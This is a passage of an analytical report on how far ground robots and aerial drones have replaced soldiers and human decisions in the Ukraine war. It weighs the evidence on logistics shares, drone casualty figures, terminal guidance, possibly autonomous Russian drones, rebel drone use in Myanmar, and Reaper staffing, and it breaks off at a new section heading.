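Some officers have estimated what share of their own forces' work robots do. The highest estimate for a large force is about 80% of frontline logistics in the Third Army Corps, one of Ukraine's best-regarded formations. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) attributes it to Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander who spoke to the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske on 13 November. He did not specify whether he meant trips or tonnes. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) reports that a second officer of the corps, Mykola Zinkevych, put the robots' share at up to 80% of logistics tasks and 90% of evacuations of the wounded during Operation Vivaldi, the corps's autumn offensive near the town of Lyman. The two men may be repeating one internal estimate, so their agreement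 is weak evidence that the figure is accurate.

Bidochko reports that ground robots handle up to 90% of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. The figure covers only that regiment, which specialises in uncrewed systems and has more operators and spare machines than an ordinary infantry brigade.

The 3rd Assault Brigade, part of the Third Army Corps, reports that its robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. At 200 to 300 kilograms a trip, 300 tons would take 1,000 to 1,500 trips, or 13% to 20% of all the missions the ministry counted that month. So a few well-equipped brigades probably accounted for much of the national total at the start of the year. The brigade also reports that robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield.

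About 95% of the brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. The 2% is a share of the robots' tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the brigade's fighting robots do.

Other forces are further behind or publish less. Units in the 7th Corps of the Air Assault Forces had completed more than 8,000 successful robot missions in 2026 by early November, just over 600 of them evacuations, according to Укрінформ's *У 7-му корпусі ДШВ за рік виконали понад 8 тисяч місій* (2026). The whole corps's total is under 5% of the national count for January to October.

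These figures show that robots can take over most of the supply work in a well-equipped force within about two years, but not that the Ukrainian army as a whole has reached that point. Ground robots have also displaced more than soldiers on foot. Heavy aerial drones bring nearly all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions, where ground robots would compete with other machines.

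### Robots that fight

Zinkevych commands NC13, the Third Army Corps's strike unit for ground robots. In an interview for *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), he described two operations in 2025 that persuaded his superiors to expand his platoon into a separate unit. In the first, his men held a position for 45 days with a single robot carrying a machine gun. In the second, robots carried out an assault, captured Russian soldiers and took ground.

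Holding a position is ordinary infantry work that normally takes several men in a trench, who need food, sleep and relief. One robot doing it for a month and a half is therefore the clearest case of a machine replacing soldiers in a combat role. But the case involves only one position, and the account comes from the commander of the unit that held it. It also provides little evidence of how such a robot would fare against a determined attack.

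Zinkevych also claims that he would need to send up to eight soldiers to destroy a dugout and kill the infantry inside, and that he now sends two robots full of explosives instead. Replacing soldiers with robots this way is plausible for that one task, since the robots don't have to come back. NC13 applies the same reasoning to its whole record and says it has saved 6,000 lives, by which Zinkevych means that robots replaced 6,000 people on strike missions.

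That total is hard to reconcile with the unit's own statistics. Over nine months it reported more than 60 assault and special operations, 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines and more than 400 strikes. Even if none of these overlap, they come to about 560 actions, which would have replaced roughly 4,500 people at eight per action. Some operations may have replaced much larger groups. But the method counts places on missions, so it could count the same eight soldiers more than once, and not all of them would have died. 24 Канал reported the figure as about 6,000 infantrymen replaced on the most dangerous parts of the front, which makes it sound like a reduction in the size of the force.

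During Vivaldi, NC13 used bomber drones to drop small explosive robots. *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026) describes other robots that each carried two grenade launchers, fired on Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the shelters. The corps says the operation regained 277 square kilometres. Reuters could not independently verify Ukrainian accounts of the fighting, although open-source analysts recorded territorial changes. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that Vivaldi was a local success and not a decisive change in the war. The territory regained does not measure the robots' contribution, because aerial drones and infantry fought in the same operation.

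The largest known robot assault failed. In late October 2026 the corps sent 28 ground robots, without any infantry, at Russian positions near Lyman. Eighteen carried paired anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers to suppress the defenders, and eight were meant to explode in the trenches. Russian sources said FPV drones and air-dropped bombs stopped them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also judged that the Russian drones had won, but expected the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attempt might succeed.

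The Khartiia brigade had carried out a fully robotic operation in late 2024, and NC13 had done something similar in 2025. This assault was new in scale, though 24 Канал called it the first in history by robots alone. The result supports 24 Канал's other point, that Ukraine lost no infantrymen in a failed assault. A commander can order such an attack without asking anyone to accept a high chance of dying, which removes one of the most common reasons soldiers refuse.

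Such attacks are still rare. In September, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* put the number of assault missions by robots with gun turrets in the dozens. The ministry counted over 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August alone.

Armed robots can also coerce people without firing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a remotely operated robot near Lyman in January 2026, probably the first surrender of its kind. The robot alone may not have persuaded them, since soldiers are more likely to surrender to a machine when aerial drones overhead would kill anyone who ran. Still, a ruler who wanted to hold a street or detain people would find the ability to coerce without firing more useful than the ability to blow up a dugout.

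### The aim to replace a third of the infantry

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, calls the gradual replacement of infantrymen with ground robots the next "revolution" in warfare. Reuters visited NC13 and reported that the corps wanted to replace around a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, The Jerusalem Post, September 2026).

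Biletskyi also told Reuters that infantry now performs 10% of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat. Ground robots do not do all of the other 90%. Aerial drones have taken over much of the scouting and killing, and troops have given up some tasks that drones made suicidal, such as moving in large groups by day. The figure is a general's impression and is not based on a list of tasks.

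The corps has until the end of December 2026 to meet its aim, and the evidence so far does not show whether it will. The results its officers gave in October and November were all for tasks (80% of logistics, 90% of evacuations and 6,000 people replaced on strike missions). Checking the aim would require counting the soldiers in forward positions when the corps set it and again at the end of the year.

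The corps might not shrink even if it meets the target. A rifleman who becomes a robot operator many kilometres behind the trenches is no longer a frontline soldier, but the army still employs him and needs him to obey. In the 7th Corps, the battalions for uncrewed systems gained personnel over the past year. Ukrainian commanders speak of robots mainly as a way to cope with a shortage of troops. An army in that position will use any soldiers it frees to fill gaps elsewhere, so its total headcount may not fall until the war ends.

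### Who is steering

Nearly all the combat described so far was remotely operated. At a command centre in the Kharkiv region, Reuters watched NC13's operators fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees, using handheld controllers and a black-and-white video feed. The decision share in such an attack is zero, even though the task share may be 100%.

Software helps the operators. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added a system that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to detect and identify people at longer range. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat put a robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, and Bidochko writes that its machine gun had AI-assisted targeting. Software that points out a possible target leaves the choice to the operator, though it may influence which targets he notices.

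*Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026), a summary of an article in the German newspaper *Bild*, claims in its headline that some robots attack Russian positions by themselves. In its account of the fighting near Lyman, however, the robots attacked without infantry alongside them, which does not mean they operated autonomously. 24 Канал describes the same assault as remotely controlled. Ганжа's summary gives no example of a robot that chose its own target, and it quotes Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who says Ukraine uses the robots mostly to move supplies and casualties.

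24 Канал also claims that in a tactic called Griffon, heavy drones set robots down more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then move "autonomously" towards their assigned targets. If that is accurate, the software navigates to a destination that people have already chosen. This would resemble terminal guidance on an aerial drone more than an autonomous weapon.

The best-described case of real autonomy involves only driving. In November 2026 a company of the National Guard's 2nd Shostka Regiment showed a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional map, which the software followed. This left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones, according to *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026). People still chose the route and the purpose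 of the trip, and the crew stayed on duty.

The need for a laser scan limits how widely the army could use this method, because somebody has to survey each route in advance and shelling can change it overnight. If the method spreads, one crew might supervise several robots at once, and the number of people per delivery would then fall, as it did with the invented dispatcher. The army also has a practical motive to adopt it, since a robot that can finish its journey without a radio link is harder to stop by jamming.

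For now, the robots need a link to their operators, and a company outside the army can cut it. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, is the army's standard way to drive ground robots remotely, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. Units have to buy and install the terminals themselves. A general who wanted to use these robots against his own government would need operators to agree to steer them and SpaceX to keep the connection on.

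The robots have not obviously concentrated control at the top, either. Officers of the Third Army Corps told Ukrainian journalists that ground robots let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. The officer running a battle can coordinate units directly from a shared live picture, without waiting for approval from the hierarchy. Bidochko presents this as a gain in speed, but it also leaves many of the decisions with the lower ranks, whose passivity mattered in Seoul. However, robot operators are further from the danger and from the people they are shooting at, and nobody has tested whether that makes them more obedient.

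### Losses and physical limits

How long a robot lasts depends heavily on the sector and on who is driving. In September 2025 a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his men had lost two robots in their last 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to an FPV drone. Near Kupiansk, in the north-east, robots have lasted only three or four missions. A unit running 60 missions a month would have to replace two robots a month at the first rate and 15 to 20 at the second, and somebody must assemble, equip and repair all of them.

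The scale of procurement suggests heavy losses. By July 2026 the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots for the year, nearly double the total for 2025, and robots had carried out 66,300 missions since January. That is about three missions for each robot contracted, but the ratio doesn't measure lifespan, because many of those robots had not yet reached the front and many in use there came from earlier orders. Still, an army that expected each robot to survive 30 missions would have little reason to order so many so quickly.

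Russia uses ground robots too, though no Russian equivalent of the DELTA count is public. Укрінформ's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* (2026) gives a Ukrainian figure of 4,073 Russian robots that Ukraine's uncrewed units had destroyed or disabled by late November. Such tallies can easily conflict, since some may include disabled robots while others count only destroyed ones. A robot that is repaired and hit again can also be counted twice, and this tally leaves out robots hit by artillery and infantry. The figure is good evidence that Russia has sent thousands of robots to the front, though it is of little use for estimating how much work they do there.

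Mines, small-arms fire, rough ground and lost connections also stop robots. In March 2026 commanders near Pokrovsk judged one route too dangerous for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot to fetch a wounded soldier. The trip of about 12 kilometres each way took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Many units drive their robots at night to avoid detection. The Lowy Institute notes that deploying the robots takes a lot of labour.

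Reuters reported that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. Of the robots' limits, this one matters most outside a war. NC13's robots can destroy a shelter with everyone in it, but they could not have carried lawmakers out of the chamber in Seoul. Guarding the gates would have been much closer to what they can already do.

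## Aerial drones in Ukraine and how far they guide themselves

Ground robots have taken over much of the transport work in some Ukrainian units, but aerial drones cause most of the deaths on both sides. Many are FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using a live video feed, usually to crash into a target. The pilot sits some kilometres behind the front and can still refuse to fly, but software now does part of the pilot's job.

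### The drones' share of casualties

Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 27 October 2026 that its drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, compares the September count of 32,739 with the General Staff's figure of 46,230 Russians killed or irrecoverably wounded by all weapons that month. By these figures, drones caused about 71% of the total.

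The two figures come from different methods. Units log each drone hit in DELTA with a video, under the same scheme of checks and points as ground robot missions. The General Staff's total is an estimate that covers every weapon. If the General Staff overestimates Russian losses, as armies often do with their enemies' losses, the drones' true share is above 71%. *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, thinks the drone count is too low because his pilots count only the losses they can verify in DELTA. An undercount would also make the true share higher.

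Other errors would make the share too high. Two crews may hit the same soldier, and a few seconds of video cannot show whether a wounded man will return to duty. A drone can also be credited with damage that another weapon did. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, wrote in an essay for War on the Rocks that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck many of the targets his team hit.

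Monthly counts of Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones show no clear trend this year. h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026) lists January to September, with counts ranging from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. Over the same period the state procurement agency contracted 300% more drones than in the previous year. Casualties have not risen with these orders because some of the drones have yet to arrive and Russian troops have learned to move in smaller groups. Ground robot missions, by contrast, quadrupled between January and October.

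Estimates from other sources fall in a similar range:

- The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. The council was promoting the country's drone industry, so it had a reason to choose a high figure, but the 60% leaves out drones that drop bombs.
- Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, put drones' share at 70% to 80% of the dead and injured on both sides, as reported in AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). This estimate is unusual in covering Ukrainian casualties too. Latvia is an ally of Ukraine and probably relies partly on Ukrainian data, so its agreement is not independent confirmation.
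- President Zelensky has given a figure of roughly 80% of Russian losses, which Tugendhat, in *Drone Wars*, repeats. It is a round number from a leader who regularly asks allies to pay for drones, and is probably too high.

Hospital records would be a useful check, because surgeons gain nothing by attributing injuries to drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* relays a 2025 figure from an unnamed medical facility that FPV drones caused 70% of injuries near Pokrovsk. Hospitals don't see soldiers who die before evacuation, and the figure is probably too high for the whole front because drone activity around Pokrovsk was unusually heavy. Medical research adds little so far. *Pattern of blast injuries. A Systematic Review* found only a few studies of injuries from current wars, with little detail about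 what kind of explosion caused them.

The best-known estimate for equipment is older. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, credited small drones with 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. This share is probably too high as well, because drones often finish off vehicles that mines or artillery have stopped. The fighting has also changed since then. According to a Ukrainian military spokesman quoted by Rushton, Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults by September 2026 because drones could reach anything within 20 kilometres of the front. An equivalent figure today would mostly cover trucks, cars and motorcycles.

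All these estimates concern one task, killing and destroying, and drones plausibly do about 70% of it. The estimates do not cover who chose the targets.

### An FPV strike, step by step

An FPV strike usually begins when a crew flying a reconnaissance drone spots a target, such as a truck under some trees. Software may help the crew to spot it. Recognition programs that once worked at 300 metres now average about a kilometre in combat, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. An officer decides that the truck is worth a drone and asks an FPV team to attack it. The team can decline, as Jajcay's did when bad weather, technical problems or electronic interference made a hit impossible.

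If the team accepts, the pilot puts on video goggles and flies the drone to the area by radio. The link is most likely to fail near the target. Soldiers there often carry jammers, which block the pilot's signal with radio noise, and a drone that drops low can lose its signal behind a hill or a row of trees. When the link fails, the pilot's video turns to static, and without help from software the drone crashes or flies on uncontrolled.

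Suppose the drone, flying at 25 metres a second, loses its signal 500 metres from a truck moving at 10 metres a second. The drone needs about 20 seconds to cover the distance, and the truck travels 200 metres in that time, so the drone would miss if it flew straight on.

Terminal guidance deals with this problem. While the picture is still clear, the pilot marks the truck on the screen and locks on. The software stores that patch of the image, finds the best match in each new video frame, and steers towards it. It updates the patch as the truck grows larger in view. If the signal fails, the drone continues the attack by itself.

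Tracking software can follow a target without classifying it as a truck, a tank or anything else. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes such software in the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. Once an operator has locked on to a target, the drone's computer follows it as a moving object that stands out from the background. A tracker like this can switch to the wrong object if another vehicle crosses in front of the target, but it cannot search for a target itself.

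A drone that searches for and selects its own targets needs a different kind of program, one that can scan an area, detect objects, identify them, and pick one to attack. People still choose the area and the kinds of object that count as targets, but they don't choose the individual target.

| Step | Standard FPV drone | With terminal guidance | Drone that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
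| Finding the target | Reconnaissance crew, sometimes with recognition software | Same | Software on the drone |
| Choosing the target | Officer and pilot | Officer and pilot | Software |
| Flying to the area | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with navigation software | Software |
| Loss of signal | Attack usually fails | Software continues the attack | No effect |
| Last approach | Pilot | Software | Software |

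The decision share is zero with terminal guidance, as it is with a standard FPV drone, but the pilot has less time to change his mind. A pilot steering by hand can abort until the moment of impact, for instance if he sees a child beside the truck. Once a guided drone has locked on to its target and lost its signal, he can't call it back. His last chance to abort comes perhaps 20 seconds before impact, when the target is still a small shape on his screen.

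### Hit rates with and without guidance

CSIS's report on Ukraine estimates that drones hit their targets around 10% to 20% of the time without autonomous navigation and 70% to 80% with it. At those rates, a crew needs an average of five to ten drones per hit without it and fewer than one and a half with it. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises the same research as a drop from eight or nine drones per target to one or two. Defense One (2026) reports a similar claim by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, that its TFL-1 module makes a drone four times as likely to hit a target that a person has already selected.

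The gain from guidance depends on the success rate without it, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Jajcay calculated from his own records that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target with a working warhead, or 20% to 30% counting the missions the team declined. Watling and Reynolds reported that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, which implies a success rate of 20% to 40%. If a good crew in decent conditions hits 43% of the time, guidance that raises the rate to 75% less than doubles it. The improvement would be much larger for a novice under heavy jamming.

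Terminal guidance very likely helps a great deal against jamming, but the fourfold improvement is less certain. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in favorable results. Nobody has published a test in which the same pilots attack similar targets with and without the software. The guided rate also uses a fairly loose standard, since CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a reasonable radius, not on an exact point.

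The software also reduces the skill a pilot needs, which helps an army short of trained people. A commander with a reluctant pilot would benefit too, because a replacement could learn the job sooner.

### How many drones carry the software

Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes the share of its drones that carry terminal guidance. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that short-range FPV drones began to get terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The industry builds millions of FPV drones a year, so "a large scale" could mean a tenth of them or most of them. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still listed terminal guidance as a technology to prioritise in March, which suggests that it was some way from standard. It added that military AI in Ukraine mainly kept a human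 in the loop.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. The Decoder reports that The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone costs as little as $350, so the module adds roughly 15% to 30% to the price. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a drone costing about $500 that comes with terminal guidance and has reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away.

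Better information is available about one Russian model, the Molniya. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version has basic guidance software, and that Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. They launched only about 400 of the more expensive Lancet that month.

Software that recognises targets seems to be much rarer than software that follows them. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio warfare specialist who advises Zelensky, said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in drones that use neural networks. He said Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon, and that Ukraine did not yet use such technology widely. The Russian state outlet RT publicised his remarks, but an adviser to Ukraine's president had little reason to exaggerate Russia's abilities, except perhaps to win money for Ukrainian developers.

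The American-made Hornet is an important exception. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes an optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. It reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 3,300 a month. The procurement agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, or 200,000 a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. At that rate, Hornets would equal less than 2% of the FPV supply.

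Ukrainian crews do not necessarily use the Hornet's full autonomy. *Ukraine deploys ex-Google CEO-backed AI Hornet drones against Russian logistics* (UNITED24 Media) describes software that highlights objects and an operator who approves a target before the drone attacks. *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) includes an interview with an officer of the First Corps Azov, which uses modified Hornets against supply roads. He said his unit picks a stretch of road, sends drones there "in hunting mode", and gives priority to certain types of vehicle and cargo. The drones could identify and strike a target without an operator, he said, but his unit's policy was for a person to decide.

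The officer was anonymous and spoke for one corps. He said that a person "usually" took the final decision, but then that the operator decided "exclusively", so there may be exceptions. Either way, only a rule stops the drones from attacking without a person's decision, as Tan said of some American weapons. Altman's article shows Russian army trucks painted with white zebra stripes and swirls, apparently to confuse the drones' recognition software.

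### Flying on a cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming without using AI. It unreels a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the pilot's commands. The drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to jam, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact.

Both armies have adopted these drones quickly. Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 374,000 of them to the army in 2025 and had delivered more than 92% as many in 2026 by April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026). Monthly deliveries have therefore nearly tripled. Vivdych reports in *20% to 70%* (2026) that fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The share is probably lower in other Ukrainian forces, since The Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable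 than Russia.

The usual argument for autonomy, in aerial drones as in ground robots, is that jamming can cut the radio link to the pilot. Fibre-optic cable weakens that argument. An army whose pilots can steer drones through a cable does not need software to finish the attack, let alone to choose the target. The pilot can also abort at the last moment, which terminal guidance may prevent.

However, a cable adds weight, so the drone carries a smaller warhead or flies less far. The Institute for the Study of War cited Beskrestnov as saying that a cable would reduce both the Molniya's payload and its range. Cable is also unusable for a Hornet flying 200 kilometres behind the lines. Each fibre-optic drone still needs its own operator, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, so cable does not help an army short of pilots.

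The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable has risen from about $300 to $2,500, and that both sides import most of their cable from China. A spool that long used to cost three to six times as much as The Fourth Law's module and now costs 25 to 50 times as much, though shorter spools are presumably cheaper. If Chinese suppliers keep prices high, guidance software will look cheap by comparison.

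Jamming may not be the main reason for using the software. The Azov officer estimated that it accounts for only about 10% of Russia's defences against drones, and the rest includes nets, interceptor drones and men with shotguns posted along the roads. He valued the software partly because it helps with navigation and identification and lets a crew launch several drones at once, none of which fibre does.

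### Interceptors

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of long-range drones, mostly Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. Vernon explains in *Fighting for Survival* that there were soon too many for traditional air defences, and that newer models flew too high and fast for anti-aircraft guns. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which chase the attacking drones. The first were oversized racing drones.

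Hitting a small aircraft at over 200 kilometres an hour by video link is difficult, so interceptors are an obvious use for terminal guidance. A blog post, *In Ukraine US supplied drones* (2026), describes one, the American-made Surveyor, which costs about $15,000 and flies at up to 280 kilometres an hour. It uses machine vision to home in on a target even when the enemy jams its communications and satellite navigation.

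Homing under jamming is terminal guidance, and the post does not establish that a Surveyor chooses its own target. Nobody has published recovered hardware or logs that would show whether it does. An interceptor would also be relatively easy to trust with choosing targets, since few other things in the night sky look like a Shahed. Even fully autonomous interceptors, like other missile defences, would be of little use to a ruler against his own people.

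### Russian drones that may choose their own targets

The best-documented candidate is the V2U, a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). The agency had recovered examples with a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module powerful enough to analyse video in flight.

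Drones in that first batch also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Calibre Defence reports that an operator could use the connection to fly the V2U like an ordinary FPV drone.

On 24 May 2025 Beskrestnov wrote that seven V2U drones had formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and dived at cars and people in the market. CSIS interprets the attack as a decision by the drones as a group, which abandoned a planned mission after detecting the crowd. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered that June and July still had modems, so a person could have chosen the market. The circling could also have been part of a prepared route, and CSIS says its explanation of how the drones coordinate is an inference.

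The V2Us that Ukraine recovered later, in October and November 2025, are stronger evidence. CSIS reports that they had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them or approved a target in flight. The V2U also reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that finds and labels objects in images. This makes it less likely that the drones were only flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades, because they would not need such a program for that. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, which seems right.

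The V2U was used in small numbers, at least at first. In May 2025 Beskrestnov counted 30 to 50 sorties a day, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month. Even if every one had been autonomous, that would equal less than 1% of the number of FPV drones that Ukraine alone received each month that year.

Nobody outside Russia knows what the V2U's developers trained it to attack. Calibre Defence thinks the drone could easily recognise tanks and howitzers, but soldiers near the front often travel in civilian cars, which a camera can't tell from any other car. Being unable to pick out soldiers' cars is a military defect in Ukraine, though it might not matter to a ruler who wanted to terrorise a rebellious town.

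The other claims rest on less:

- Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion piece, asserts that a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. A missing connection is compatible with this, but also with a drone that lost its signal after a person had locked on. Wreckage without a modem would rule out the second explanation.
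- A senior Ukrainian officer named Klochkov called the Shahed MS001 a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target, according to *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. His evidence was the same Nvidia module. The module proves that the drone has computing power, which it could equally use for navigation or for following a target someone had chosen.
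- The manufacturer of the Lancet has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, reportedly with the help of its guidance software. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video for CSIS thought the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, published a study with the technology outlet AIN in November 2026 on Russian work to automate jet drones and cruise missiles. Its tracing of researchers, patents and negotiations between companies is good evidence of what Russia intends to build. The study also mentions that American Tomahawk missiles already compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Several modern drones navigate in a similar way, but this method does not select their targets.

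On this evidence, the decision share in the drone war is above zero but very small. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, similarly concluded in September 2026 that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

### Drones in the hands of rebels

Cheap drones are also available to people fighting their governments. If a drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a government truck that cost a hundred times as much, the technology may weaken governments more than it helps them.

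Events in Myanmar seemed to confirm this for a while. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups bought Chinese hobby and farm drones and adapted them to drop home-made bombs. These drones were their only air force. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies began an offensive in northern Shan State, using drones to bomb army outposts before the infantry attacked. In January 2024 almost 2,400 soldiers, including six brigadier generals, surrendered in the town of Laukkai. That April the opposition sent about 30 drones to attack military sites in the capital, Naypyidaw, though they seem to have done little damage.

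The drones only partly explain these victories. The alliance had thousands of experienced fighters, the garrison at Laukkai was surrounded, and China, angry about scam compounds along its border, did little at first to stop the offensive.

The junta then copied its enemies by buying Chinese drones in large numbers and training units to fly them. It also deployed jammers and kept using its jets, which the rebels could not match. China tightened controls on drone exports and put pressure on the armies along its border. In October 2025 Jonathan Head reported for the BBC that the military had taken three weeks to recapture the town of Kyaukme, which rebels had captured the year before after months of fighting.

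Rebels elsewhere have learned the same techniques. *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel* describes drone wounds to the head, neck and arms, whereas roadside bombs had mostly injured the legs and pelvis. Such groups can make territory much more dangerous for a government to hold. But their advantage lasts only until the government buys the same equipment, and it can usually buy more of it, along with jammers. Ukraine has kept pace with a larger enemy because it has a state budget, its own factories and rich allies, and few rebels have any of these.

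Drones would also not have helped the lawmakers in Seoul, who needed soldiers to hesitate. Attacking soldiers from the air gives them a reason to stay together and shoot back, although it can also lead them to surrender, as at Laukkai.

Myanmar's generals also still needed soldiers. In February 2024, while losing towns, they began enforcing a conscription law that had gone unused for years, and they have since drafted tens of thousands of people. Their drones helped them retake territory, but they needed the conscripts to attack and hold it.

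## How many people a drone force needs

Besides infantry to hold ground, an army with drones needs people to run them, sometimes a great many. The United States learned this early because it was the first country to fly armed drones around the clock.

### The people behind a Reaper

The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed, propeller-driven aircraft that a crew can fly from thousands of kilometres away. The Air Force counts the Reaper's work in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps one aircraft over an area day and night, usually with four aircraft taking turns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the staff behind one patrol at about 170 people, for either the Reaper or its smaller predecessor, the Predator. The figure is historical, since the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018.

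Two people control the aircraft: a pilot, and a sensor operator who aims the camera and the laser that guides the missiles. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and training. According to a 2014 report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, the Air Force set the ideal number of pilots at ten per patrol in 2008, but its officials later thought this was too few for everything the units had to do. With ten sensor operators to match, about 20 of the 170 people, or 12%, worked at the controls.

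An Air Force breakdown from the early 2010s shows roughly where the rest worked. About 60 people were at an airfield near the war zone, nearly all of them mechanics, with a few crews to launch and land the aircraft. A little over 40, including most of the pilots, ran the missions from the United States. Another 65 or so handled the video and the intercepted signals.

The Global Hawk, a larger unarmed drone, follows a planned route while its pilot supervises with a mouse and keyboard. Its more automatic flight did not mean it needed fewer people. One patrol took about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts, though the Air Force warned against a direct comparison because the Global Hawk collects far more intelligence. Flying had never required many people, so automating it saved few, and better cameras gave analysts more work.

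By 2019 the Air Force had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 authorised posts, a shortfall of 28%, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). The training unit also lacked instructors, and GAO found that officials had temporarily shortened the course to cope. The Washington Times (2020) reported that operators were working longer shifts and flying consecutive missions without rest, and that many had left for the Air National Guard or private firms.

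Crewed aircraft might not have needed fewer people. Keeping a fighter jet over the same valley all year would also take mechanics, analysts and several pilots per seat, as well as tankers to refuel it. The Reaper did clearly reduce the number of people in danger.

### Crews and workshops in Ukraine

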